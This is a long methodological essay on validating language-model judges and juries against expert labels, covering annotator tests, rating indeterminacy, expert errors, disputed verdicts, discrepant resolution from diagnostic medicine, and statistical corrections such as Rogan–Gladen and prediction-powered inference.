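Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. One contained expert votes from MT-Bench, the source of the claim that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. GPT-4o matched the majority of those experts 68% of the time, and pairs of experts agreed 66% of the time. But with a basic prompt, none of the six models passed the test on this dataset. Each expert labelled only about 82 items on average, so the failure doesn't prove that the models were worse than the experts.

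*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that doesn't require knowing who gave which label. The procedure repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures the change in agreement. By default, a judge passes if the researchers are confident that it raises disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if human graders have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by up to 0.04.

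Judges given a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. One dataset, of small photographs, had known correct labels, so the researchers could use it to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

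The test becomes uninformative when people hardly agree, because a judge that answers at random may pass. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend it only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement among the graders in the astronomy study was slightly below that threshold.

Nagl and colleagues used the original test to check the judges in *BenGER*. They selected 45 solutions to German legal cases. People wrote 15 of these alone and 15 with AI help, and models wrote the other 15. Three graders from a pool of five marked each solution blind. The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had a correlation of 0.76 with the human grades and a kappa of 0.60. Two judges from different companies passed the test on human-written solutions.

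Nagl and colleagues claim this pass only for human-written work, but the benchmark mainly uses its judge to score AI systems. The result may not carry over to AI systems' work, because fluent writing can hide a missing step in a legal argument. The sample was also very small. Each grader marked about 18 solutions that people wrote alone or with AI and about nine written by models, whereas Calderon and colleagues give 30 as the minimum for the t-test.

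The test also favours judges that follow the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always predicts the experts' majority vote earns a perfect score on their companion measure for ranking judges. A judge that sides with a minority scores lower, even when the minority is right. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, judges that followed the larger of two groups passed at high rates, while those that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger one dominated.

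### What a majority label leaves out

A majority label also hides each grader's own doubt. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a single grader may consider more than one verdict reasonable. Most validation studies force the grader to choose one. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking graders to list every verdict they consider reasonable.

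Suppose 100 people judge whether a comment is toxic. In one case, 55 think it is clearly toxic and 45 think it clearly isn't. In another, 40 think it is clearly toxic, 30 think it clearly isn't, and 30 consider both answers reasonable. If those 30 must choose and split evenly, the vote is 55 to 45 in both cases. But 55% of people accept "toxic" as a reasonable answer in the first case, and 70% do in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal this difference unless the task covers doubtful cases, for example by offering a "maybe" option with instructions on when to use it.

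The loss matters because people and models may handle doubtful cases differently when they have to choose. Suppose that 20 of 100 comments are clearly toxic, 50 are clearly harmless, and 30 are toxic on one reasonable reading. People and two invented judges all agree on the clear ones. The table shows how they handle the other 30, and how often each judge matches people across all 100.

| | Forced choice on the 30 | Answers listed as reasonable | Matches people's forced choices | Matches people on what might be toxic |
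|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | Not toxic | Both | | |
| **Judge A** | Not toxic | Not toxic | 100% | 70% |
| **Judge B** | Toxic | Both | 70% | 100% |

A website that wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic should use Judge B, but a forced-choice validation would select Judge A.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. They found that validation with forced choices could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected. However, their toxicity example depends on an assumption about how many of the people who didn't call a comment toxic would still have accepted that label, because the original dataset recorded only forced choices. The table shows how often two of the judges made the same decision as people about whether to flag a comment.

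| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 61% | 66% | 68% | 55% | 42% |
| **Mistral Small** | 6% | 26% | 52% | 84% | 100% |

Claude is the better choice if the share is 20% or less, and Mistral is better if it is 30% or more. Mistral's figures could have come from a judge that flagged nearly every comment. Such a judge would match people only once the assumption made nearly every comment count as toxic. The example shows that changing the reference labels can reverse a ranking, but not that Mistral was better at identifying toxicity.

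The choice of measure can also change which judge ranks first. With the assumed share at 0%, Claude ranked first on simple agreement. Mistral ranked first on mean squared error, calculated here from the probabilities that people and the judge would accept each label, although its decisions matched people's only 6% of the time. A measure that uses more information is therefore not always safer. The measure should reflect the decision the judge will be used to make.

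In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that one rating per item was as useful as three for choosing a judge, if the single rating came from a task that covered doubtful cases. Lists of the marks each expert considers reasonable can also help explain why experts disagree. If the stricter Thai examiner had listed both high and low marks as reasonable, the main problem would have been the unclear regulation. If that examiner had accepted only low marks, the examiners would have had a difference in standards to settle.

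### When the expert is wrong

Labels can also be wrong when the experts are confident and the rubric is clear. Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, a study of ratings of classroom teaching, warns that common measures of label quality can miss such errors. Suppose that the expert labels are wrong on 10% of criteria:

| Judge | True accuracy | Agreement with the expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Makes no errors** | 100% | 90% |
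| **Wrong on 5%, independently of the experts** | 95% | 86% |
| **Repeats every expert error and makes no others** | 90% | 100% |

The least accurate judge gets the best score.

Chandra and colleagues (October 2026) found expert errors in *TheoPhysEval*, a set of unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra reached the right final answer on 49 of the 50 problems. Several of its answers were first counted as wrong, but the model had found errors in the human solutions. Because it was solving problems rather than grading them, the result doesn't show how well it would judge other work. Expert errors are also unusually easy to confirm in calculations, where others can check each step. It would be much harder to prove an expert wrong about whether an explanation is clear.

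Expert errors matter more as judges improve. Suppose an expert is wrong on 5% of criteria and a judge on 20%, independently. When they disagree, the expert is wrong about 17% of the time. If the judge's error rate falls to 2%, that share rises to about 72%, so counting every disagreement against the judge would be wrong most of the time.

### What experts still add when models know more

Expert graders establish facts, such as whether a calculation is correct, and apply a standard for what is good enough. Models may become better than experts at establishing facts, but knowing more doesn't give them the authority to set the standard. A model that knew the whole Thai legal code would still need the Bar Council to decide how many marks a candidate should lose for omitting a section. Expert labels on criteria like this record what the profession requires, provided the experts have first settled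 their differences.

On factual criteria, experts can measure a jury that is more accurate than they are, if their errors are independent of the jury's and their own error rate is known. For pass/fail verdicts:

jury's error rate = (disagreement rate − experts' error rate) / (1 − 2 × experts' error rate)

If experts are wrong on 10% of criteria and disagree with the jury on 13.2%, the jury's error rate is (0.132 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 4%. This estimate is sensitive to the experts' error rate. If that rate is actually 12%, the same disagreement implies that the jury is wrong on only 1.6% of criteria. The formula also assumes that experts and the jury make mistakes independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, it underestimates the jury's error rate. Experts should therefore grade before they see the jury's verdicts, which could influence their own.

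Evaluators can estimate the experts' error rate by including some items with known answers. Mao created such items for the astronomy judge by pairing each question with papers retrieved for a different one, so the correct answer should almost always have been "not addressed". GPT-4.1 still classified the papers as engaging with the question in 18 of 90 cases, compared with 67 when it was given the right papers. This test revealed a fault in the judge even though the human graders disagreed about the ordinary items. Evaluators could use the same mismatched pairs to test the graders.

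Experts should also write down the reasons for their verdicts, because a bare pass or fail gives a reviewer no reasoning to inspect. The human solutions in *TheoPhysEval* could be corrected because they contained steps to check.

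## What would expert labels on the disputed verdicts add?

An evaluator who can afford only a few expert labels might use them on the verdicts that the juries dispute. The two *AsymmetryZero* juries disagreed on 67 of 429 criteria, so experts could settle every dispute by labeling less than a sixth of the criteria. Those labels would show which jury is more accurate and by how many percentage points, but not how accurate either jury is overall, because both could be wrong on any number of the criteria where they agree.

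### How disputed verdicts differ from the rest

*ReviewMap* (Na and Kim, 2026) used panels of three language models to sort comments from peer reviews of AI papers. The models decided whether each comment checks a paper against its claims or scholarly standards, judges the value of the paper's contribution, or does neither. Five people with a background in machine learning labelled the same 470 comments without seeing the models' labels or each other's. The table shows how often each panel's verdict matched the label most of the people chose.

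| Panel | All three models agreed | The models disagreed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open-weight** (Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4, Nemotron 3 Super) | 95.8% of 401 | 56.5% of 69 | 90.0% |
| **Frontier** (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6) | 94.7% of 430 | 57.5% of 40 | 91.5% |

On disputed comments, the panels contradicted the human majority about 43% of the time, eight to ten times as often as on unanimous ones. An hour of expert grading will therefore correct far more verdicts if the experts spend it on disputed comments. Some of these contradictions may be reasonable differences of opinion, since the five people also disagreed with each other on 118 of the 470 comments.

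However, disputes were too rare to account for all the errors. The open-weight panel differed from the human majority on 47 comments and was unanimous on 17 of them. The stronger models in the frontier panel agreed with each other more often. Their panel differed from the human majority on 40 comments and was unanimous on 23 of them.

The ranking of judges can also change on disputed items. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested how well models check the sources in AI-written reports. They produced one long report on 25 subjects and altered about 60% of its claims to introduce errors or mismatched sources. For each of the report's 624 pairs of a claim and a cited web page, a judge decided whether the page was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the claim, which made 1,248 verdicts. Six models graded everything first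 and were unanimous on 870 verdicts. One human reviewer then checked all the verdicts and settled the 378 disputes.

The researchers scored eight judges against the resulting labels. Their main measure was F1, applied here to finding good citations rather than faults.

| Question and judge | F1, all verdicts | F1, disputed verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevance:** GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | 0.832 |
| **Relevance:** Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | 0.420 |
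| **Support:** Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.750 | 0.672 |
| **Support:** GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 0.780 |

GPT-5.4-mini rose from sixth place to first on factual support. Part of this change may be noise, because only 115 of the disputes concerned support, and the eight judges' confidence intervals overlapped even on the full set. F1 also rises when more items should pass, so the higher score doesn't mean the disputed citations were easier for GPT-5.4-mini to judge.

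GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, the leaders on the full set, were also among the six models that graded everything first. This helps them on the full set, where 870 of the labels are verdicts both had already voted for, but hurts them on the disputed set, which leaves out everything all six agreed on. Neither set fairly compares these two judges with the six that had no part in the labelling.

### Why the agreed verdicts cancel out

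Suppose two juries give pass/fail verdicts on *N* criteria, and experts correctly label every criterion on which they disagree. Let *f* be the number of disputes in which the experts side with the frontier jury, and *c* the number in which they side with the compact jury. On the agreed criteria, both juries are right or both are wrong. Let *g* be the unknown number on which both are right. Then:

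frontier jury's accuracy = (*g* + *f*) / *N*

compact jury's accuracy = (*g* + *c*) / *N*

difference in accuracy = (*f* − *c*) / *N*

The unknown *g* appears in both accuracies and cancels when we subtract one from the other, so labels on the disputed verdicts give exactly the same difference as labels on every criterion would. But they don't narrow the range of *g*, which could be anything from zero to the number of agreed verdicts.

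In a hypothetical study with 429 verdicts, two juries disagree on 70, and the experts side with the frontier jury on 50 of those and the compact jury on 20. The frontier jury is more accurate by 30/429, or 7.0 percentage points. Its accuracy could be anywhere from 50/429 (11.7%), if both juries were wrong on all 359 agreed verdicts, to 409/429 (95.3%), if both were right on all of them. The table shows some less extreme possibilities.

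| Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong | Frontier jury's accuracy | Compact jury's accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 95.3% | 88.3% | 7.0 points |
| **5%** | 91.2% | 84.2% | 7.0 |
| **10%** | 87.0% | 80.0% | 7.0 |
| **20%** | 78.6% | 71.6% | 7.0 |
| **30%** | 70.2% | 63.2% | 7.0 |

The last column is useful to an organisation choosing between the two juries, but deciding whether either jury is accurate enough to use requires knowing which row applies.

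The same reasoning applies to the six models that first graded the citations, because any two of them can disagree only on disputed verdicts. On the 263 disputes about relevance, the models matched the human label between 38% and 85% of the time, a gap of about 124 verdicts. If the human labels are right, the best model was therefore about 20 percentage points more accurate than the worst across all 624 relevance verdicts, regardless of how many unanimous verdicts were wrong.

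The two *ReviewMap* panels show how much such labels can miss. The kappa between the panels was 0.836, which implies that they disagreed on about 23 of the 470 comments. Labels on those 23 would have put the frontier panel ahead by seven comments, or 1.5 points, exactly as the full set of labels does. They would have missed about 32 comments on which both panels chose the same label and most people chose another. (The panels had three labels to choose from, so both could also be wrong in a dispute. Such an item counts against both and cancels too.)

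The proof assumes that the experts are right. If they mislabel a share *q* of the disputes, regardless of which jury is correct, then on average:

observed margin = (1 − 2*q*) × true margin

If the expert error rate *q* is 10%, an observed margin of 30 verdicts would imply a true margin of 37.5, or 8.7 points instead of 7.0. Experts probably make more errors on disputes than on other items, since many disputes are hard or unclear.

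### Could the difference be due to chance?

The 7.0 points describe those 429 criteria. Another set of criteria might have suited the compact jury better. The usual check is McNemar's test, which the American psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the disputes. If the juries were equally accurate in general, each dispute would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The test measures how far the result departs from an even split:

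(*f* − *c*)² / (*f* + *c*) = 30² / 70 = 12.9

If the juries were equally accurate, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 20 would occur about four times in 10,000. For a 50 to 20 split, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about 3.2 to 10.8 percentage points. A split of 40 to 30 would give a statistic of 1.4, which chance could easily produce. Experts would have to side with the same jury on about 43 of the 67 disputes in the *AsymmetryZero* study for the test to reject equal accuracy at the 5% level.

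McNemar's test assumes that disputes are independent, which is doubtful when the same criteria recur. Looram and colleagues gave the same tasks to four AI systems, so one criterion could produce up to four disputes. If the two juries read its wording differently, an expert who decides what the wording means may settle all four. If the 70 disputes in the example came in pairs settled this way, the experts would have made 35 independent decisions, 25 for the frontier jury and 10 for the compact one, and the test value would be 6.4. If the disputes came in groups of four, it would be about 3.2, below the usual threshold. The difference in the sample would still be 7.0 points, but it would be much weaker evidence about other criteria.

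One remedy is to treat all the disputes from one task as a unit. The evaluator scores each dispute +1 if the experts side with the frontier jury and −1 if they side with the compact jury, then adds up the scores for each task. A computer reverses the signs of a random set of these task totals, so disputes from the same task always change sign together. It repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the grand total is at least as far from zero as the original.

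In its guidance on diagnostic tests, the FDA avoids the problem of dependent samples by assuming that each patient provides only one, and it tells companies with repeated samples to consult its statisticians. Leung and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the 624 pairs as if they were independent. All the pairs came from one report and many concerned the same subject, so the intervals may be too narrow.

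### Discrepant resolution in medicine

Medical researchers faced the same problem in the 1990s, when laboratories that had relied on growing chlamydia bacteria in a culture began to detect the infection by copying the bacteria's DNA. According to the US CDC's 2002 guidelines, *Screening Tests To Detect Chlamydia trachomatis and Neisseria gonorrhoeae Infections*, culture rarely gives a false positive but misses some infections. When a DNA test found one of the missed infections, a comparison with culture counted the result as a false positive. Errors in the reference can distort measured sensitivity even more. In *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) cite a hypothetical test that detects 98% of cases but appears to detect only 67.1%.

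Most researchers who evaluated chlamydia and gonorrhoea tests tried to solve the problem with discrepant resolution. They ran the new test and the older one on everyone, then used a third test, called the resolver, wherever the first two disagreed. If the resolver contradicted the older test, they changed that test's result. They left the agreed results unchanged and recalculated sensitivity and specificity from the revised table. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department* (2010), this raised the estimated specificity of a DNA test from 88.6% to 93.6%, and the share of its positive results that counted as correct from 71.0% to 84.3%.

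An evaluator of juries would do the same thing by using the frontier jury's verdicts as labels, having experts correct the disputed ones, and reporting accuracy against the corrected set. In the hypothetical study, the frontier jury would score 95.3% and the compact jury 88.3%, as in the top row of the table. These are the highest accuracies consistent with the disputes, and they are correct only if the juries never make the same mistake.

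Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that the method overestimates both sensitivity and specificity, even with a perfect resolver. Because only the disputed cases are relabeled, agreement can rise but never fall. The FDA points out that even a coin toss would improve the apparent result. If an evaluator settled the 67 *AsymmetryZero* disputes by tossing a coin, the compact jury's agreement with the revised labels would rise from 84% to about 92%.

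The method also had defenders. Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, compared it with relying on culture alone, which was often the practical alternative. They studied the version that retests only people who are positive on the new test and negative on culture. Its specificity estimates had a small bias, generally smaller than that from culture alone. Its sensitivity estimates were less dependable, because even a few false positives from culture changed them a great deal.

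For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 people have an infection, and a new test classifies everyone correctly. Culture detects 35 of the infections and gives false positives for five healthy people. The resolver confirms the 15 infections that only the new test found. Nobody retests the five false positives, so they are still counted as infections, and the new test seems to have missed five of 55. Its estimated sensitivity is 91%, when its true sensitivity is 100%.

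Hadgu replied to the defenders in a second paper, *Discrepant analysis*, which argued that the method has a worse fault than bias. A test should not help set the standard it is measured against, but the new test's results influence who counts as infected by determining who gets the resolver.

Hawkins and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They show that correcting the disputes always raises the estimates, which can move them closer to the truth or further from it. Worked examples from the FDA and from their paper show both outcomes when the resolver corrects every dispute.

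| Example | Sensitivity against the older test | After correcting the disputes | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FDA** | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| **Hawkins and colleagues** | 90.0% | 98.6% | 95.6% |

In the FDA's example, both tests missed six patients with the condition. Correcting the disputed cases left those six errors in place and raised an estimate that was already too high. In the other example, most of the cases that the new test seemed to miss were false alarms by the older test, so removing them improved the estimate. The true figure in that example comes from using a perfect resolver on samples of both agreed and disputed cases. Without such a check, a researcher couldn't tell which situation applied.

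The FDA's 2007 guidance rejects discrepant resolution. The agency knew of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the disputed cases alone, even when a reference standard is used to resolve them. Researchers must also check at least some of the agreed cases. Resolving disputes with anything other than a reference standard, including a rerun of either original test, provides little or no information about how good the new test is. The same objections apply to using a third jury to settle disputes between the first two. The third jury may share the frontier jury's mistakes, and its votes would then make the frontier jury look better than it is.

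Researchers still use discrepant resolution despite the criticism. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review by Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), found that methodologists typically advise against it. The review also describes modified versions that check some agreed cases, but says more research is needed on whether these remove enough of the bias. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test* (2022) reported a sensitivity of 100% for detecting chlamydia in urine "after discrepant resolution". The DNA sequencing used to resolve the disagreements matched the new test on only three of the 11 disputed samples. This suggests that the older test was right more often, which the recalculated sensitivity does not show.

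Leung and colleagues avoided the main fault of discrepant resolution by having their reviewer check the unanimous verdicts too. But the reviewer checked the models' verdicts rather than grading the citations independently, and confirmed all 870. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on about 9% of their unanimous verdicts, although the task was different and often ambiguous. Having someone grade a sample of the 870 without seeing the models' verdicts would show whether the reviewer had deferred to the models.

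### Can the disputes show how much better one jury is?

The FDA's guidance says that applying a reference standard to the disputes can show which of two tests is right more often, but that "you cannot quantify how much more". This does not contradict the proof above, which concerns a different quantity.

In the FDA's example of 220 patients, the new test is right in eight of the nine disputes. It is therefore right about seven more patients than the older test, which makes its accuracy 3.2 percentage points higher (7/220).

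Calculating the differences in sensitivity and specificity requires more than labels on the disputed cases. Six of the nine disputed patients have the condition, and the new test detects five of them while the older test detects one, a difference of four. To convert this into a difference in sensitivity, we must divide by the number of patients who have the condition, including those on whom the tests agree. That number is 51, so the difference is 7.8 percentage points. With labels only on the disputed cases, we would know only that the number is between six and 217, which puts the difference between 1.8 and 66.7 percentage points. The new test also gives three fewer false alarms, and converting that into a difference in specificity requires the number of healthy patients.

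We also can't work out the ratio of the two tests' total errors from the disputes alone. The older test makes eight times as many errors as the newer one among the disputes, but only about twice as many overall, when we include the errors both tests share.

Like agreement, the difference in accuracy depends on the mix of patients. With four times as many healthy people in the FDA's example, the difference would shrink from 3.2 points to 2.2. Similarly, if experts measure the difference between two juries on mostly poor work, it may change on better work. To predict the change, evaluators need the juries' sensitivity and specificity, which they can't estimate without expert labels on some of the verdicts where the juries agree.

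### Types of error and faulty criteria

Expert labels also show the direction of each mistake. Two judges in the citation study had similar F1 scores on factual support but made very different errors. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | F1 | Supported claims rejected, out of 115 | Unsupported claims accepted, out of 509 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 0.671 | 21 | about 71 |
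| **gpt-oss-120b** | 0.649 | 54 | about 12 |

A publisher worried about false claims would prefer gpt-oss-120b, which was also a member of the *AsymmetryZero* frontier jury. A developer who uses the verdicts as a training signal might avoid it, because it rejects nearly half of all good citations and so could train a model to cite less. Expert labels on only the claims where gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.4-mini disagree would be enough to show that GPT-5.4-mini accepts 33 more supported claims and about 59 more unsupported ones than gpt-oss-120b.

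Expert labels on the disputed verdicts can't reveal a bias that all the judges share. The human reviewer passed 79.3% of the sources as relevant, while the eight judges passed between 42.9% and 72.0%. Every judge was stricter than the reviewer, but comparing the judges with each other would show only that some were stricter than others.

In this case, the criterion itself may explain much of the strictness. One altered claim in the report described a Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum. The textbook is relevant to the claim but doesn't support it. However, the instructions for judging relevance also included whether the page provides "supporting information for the claims", so a judge that followed them could reasonably fail the textbook on relevance too. Leung and colleagues found that this overlap between relevance and support was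 the most common cause of disputes about relevance.

A low score on those disputes may therefore reflect how a model interpreted the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest of the eight judges on relevance but second highest on factual support, as one might expect if it spots factual errors and penalises them under both questions. The ranking might have been quite different if the reviewer had used the stricter reading of relevance. Rewriting the relevance criterion would therefore be more useful here than replacing the judge.

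Experts can show when a dispute comes from a criterion's wording by recording why the judges disagreed as well as who was right. If many disputes about one criterion have this cause, whoever wrote it should clarify it and the juries should grade the work again. Counting those disputes as errors would penalize a jury for reading an ambiguous criterion differently from the experts.

### When should a jury pass a verdict to an expert?

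Labels can also help an organisation decide which verdicts to send to experts in routine use. A simple rule is to send every verdict on which the judges disagree. The *ReviewMap* data show what this rule would achieve if we treat the human majority as correct.

| Panel | Comments sent to experts | Errors corrected | Errors left | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open-weight** | 69 of 470 | 30 | 17 | 96.4% |
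| **Frontier** | 40 of 470 | 17 | 23 | 95.1% |

The weaker panel is slightly more accurate because it disagrees more often, so it sends more of its errors to experts. The difference is only six comments, and the experts have to grade 29 more. Still, the comparison shows that the best jury to use alone may not be the best one to combine with expert review, because judges that tend to make the same mistakes rarely disagree when they are wrong.

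Whether to escalate a verdict to an expert depends on the costs of an expert label and a wrong verdict. If a label costs $20 and a wrong verdict costs $100, escalation is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 20%. At these invented prices, the open-weight panel should escalate its disputed verdicts, which were wrong 43.5% of the time, but not its unanimous ones, which were wrong 4.2% of the time. If a wrong verdict cost $1,000, the threshold would fall to 2%, and the panel should escalate its unanimous verdicts too.

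Larger juries allow finer rules for choosing which verdicts to send to an expert, because a lone dissenter may be a weaker sign of error than an even split. In the citation study, only one of the six models dissented in 44% of the disputes, and the models split evenly in 12%. Ignoring lone dissenters would send far fewer verdicts to the reviewer, but to judge whether that was safe, an evaluator would need to know how often the dissenter was right. For the compact *AsymmetryZero* jury, sending every 3–2 verdict to an expert would mean sending nearly a third of its verdicts, so expert labels on a few dozen of each kind of split could save a good deal of money.

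The labels must also include some unanimous verdicts. Na and Kim warn against treating a unanimous vote as a reason to skip inspection. In the example, the 4.2% error rate that justified accepting unanimous votes was known only because people had labelled all 470 comments. With labels on only the disputed verdicts, the organisation would know that escalating them was worthwhile, but not how many errors it was accepting elsewhere.

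## How can a few expert labels validate a large set of verdicts?

If experts grade the disputed verdicts and a random sample of a few dozen agreed ones, an evaluator can estimate each jury's overall accuracy without having experts grade every verdict.

### A sample in two parts

In the hypothetical study of 429 verdicts, experts settled all 70 disputes, 50 in favour of the frontier jury and 20 in favour of the compact one. Suppose they also grade 60 of the 359 agreed verdicts, drawn at random, and find that 54 are right. Each part of the sample then counts according to its share of all the verdicts:

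accuracy = (share disputed × accuracy on disputed verdicts) + (share agreed × accuracy on agreed verdicts)

For the frontier jury, this gives (70/429) × (50/70) + (359/429) × (54/60), or 87.0%. By the same calculation, the compact jury's accuracy is 80.0%.

Without the weights, the accuracy estimates would be badly wrong because disputes make up 16% of the verdicts but 54% of the labels. Simply counting correct verdicts among the 130 labels would put accuracy at 80% for the frontier jury and 57% for the compact jury.

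A different sample of 60 agreed verdicts might have contained more or fewer errors. The juries agreed on a share of 0.837 of the verdicts, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × 0.837 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 60), or 6.4 points. It shrinks to 5.8 points because the experts graded a sixth of all the agreed verdicts. The frontier jury's accuracy is therefore 87%, give or take six points, which is a range of about 12 points, compared with more than 80 when only the disputes were labeled.

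Labelling every dispute isn't always the best use of a budget. The table compares this plan with drawing 130 verdicts at random from all 429, assuming the juries are as accurate as before.

| Verdicts that experts label | Margin for the frontier jury's accuracy | Margin for the difference between the juries |
|---|---|---|
| **All 70 disputed, 60 agreed** | ±5.8 points | None, for these 429 verdicts |
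| **130 at random** | ±4.8 points | ±5.7 points |

An evaluator choosing between the juries should label every dispute, because agreed verdicts affect both juries' scores equally. An evaluator who only needs to know whether a single jury is good enough should spend more of the budget on agreed verdicts, where most of the uncertainty lies.

The expert-labeled sample needs to include items on which the judges agree, because judges can unanimously miss a large share of faults. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models checked feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The 14 models unanimously accepted more than a quarter of the feedback that human experts had rejected.

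When most of the work is poor, the evaluator should also sample agreed passes and agreed fails separately. If only 40 of the 359 agreed verdicts were passes, a random sample of 60 would contain about seven passes. Good work that both juries rejected is even harder to measure. Suppose experts grade 60 of the 319 agreed fails and find three that deserved to pass. That implies about 16 such cases among all 319, so the estimate of sensitivity would depend heavily on three labels. A study that needs a precise estimate of sensitivity must label many more agreed fails.

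Sometimes the experts find no errors at all. If a share *p* of the agreed verdicts is wrong, a random sample of *n* will contain no errors with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. By this "rule of three", if *n* labels reveal no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If all 60 agreed verdicts had been right, up to 5% of the 359, or about 18, could still have been wrong. To show that the error rate is below 1%, an evaluator would need about 300 labels without an error. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on about 9% of their unanimous verdicts, yet a random sample of 20 such verdicts would contain no errors 15% of the time.

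### Correcting a benchmark score

Many developers care less about a jury's accuracy than about the score it gives an AI system. A high agreement rate with experts doesn't guarantee that this score is accurate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge that matches the truth 90% of the time can report a score up to 10 points too high or too low. The judge is guaranteed to rank two systems correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points, and leading models often differ by only a few.

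The error can also penalize better systems. If a system is right wherever the judge is right, it can improve only on questions the judge gets wrong. When those questions have two possible answers, the judge marks each improvement as a new mistake. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to mark the ten best models on a public leaderboard, the ranking changed greatly, even though Llama was right on 79% of the questions.

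Expert labels can correct the score in two main ways. The older method comes from Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it for medical screening tests in 1978. It starts from the fact that a jury's passes include good work it correctly passed and bad work it wrongly passed:

observed pass rate = (true pass rate × sensitivity) + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true pass rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

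true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The compact jury in the invented table of 100 criteria had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 92.5%. If it passes 28.5% of a new system's work, the corrected pass rate is (0.285 + 0.925 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.925 − 1), or 40%.

This method assumes that the jury makes errors at the same rates on the new system's work as on the labelled work. That would be false if, for example, the new system writes more fluently and its faults are harder to spot. The correction also magnifies any uncertainty in the error rates. The jury passed 12 of only 20 pieces of good work, so the 95% interval for its 60% sensitivity runs from about 36% to 81%. This alone leaves the corrected pass rate anywhere between 29% and 74%. If the jury passed only 5% of a system's work, the formula would give an impossible corrected rate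 of about −5%.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the jury's error rates to stay the same from one system to another. Experts label a random sample of the system's own work, and the evaluator uses the sample to measure how far the jury's score is off:

corrected pass rate = jury's pass rate on unlabelled work + (experts' pass rate − jury's pass rate, both on labelled work)

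Suppose a jury passes 30% of 2,000 unlabelled answers. On another 200 answers from the same system, experts pass 62 (31%) and the jury passes 54 (27%). The jury was four points too strict on the labelled answers, so the corrected pass rate is 34%.

The gain in precision depends on how often the jury and the experts disagree on individual answers. If they disagree on 28 of the 200, the corrected score has a margin of ±5.5 points, compared with ±6.4 for the experts' 31% alone. Dorner and colleagues describe a refinement that takes a weighted average of the two estimates, giving the jury more weight when its verdicts track the experts' more closely and almost none when the jury is very poor. With the best weight, the estimate in this example is 32.9% with a margin of ±5.0 points, about as precise as 334 expert labels without a jury.

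Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of the work the score describes. If the evaluator labels mostly disputes, the correction must use the same weights as the two-part sample. The method also needs fresh labels for every system, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse one set. A developer who compares dozens of versions each week may have to accept the stronger assumption behind the Rogan–Gladen correction, then check it by labelling some of the newest version's work. Neither method can correct for mistakes in the expert labels.

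### How many labels a judge can save

Cheap verdicts can't replace expert labels indefinitely, however many of them there are. With an unlimited supply, the best possible correction makes each expert label worth

1 / (1 − *r*²)

labels, where *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that this can't exceed two if the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades. At best, such a judge halves the number of labels needed.

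To see where the limit comes from, suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge's verdict is also right on 90. The most informative judge with this accuracy rejects all ten wrong answers and ten of the right ones. Every answer it passes is right, but only half of those it rejects are wrong, so the evaluator still needs experts to find out how many of the rejected answers were good. Here *r*² is 0.44 and each label is worth 1.8. The value approaches 2 as the system and the judge approach perfect accuracy.

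The proof applies most directly to new systems that may be better than any available judge. The *AsymmetryZero* tasks were different because the systems failed most of them, and a jury can easily be right more often than a system that usually fails. But the same arithmetic, with passes and fails swapped, shows that a jury no more accurate than a rule that fails everything can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. A more accurate jury may not save many labels either. The jury in the invented table was right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for failing everything, yet it would make each expert label only as useful as 1.4 labels without a jury.

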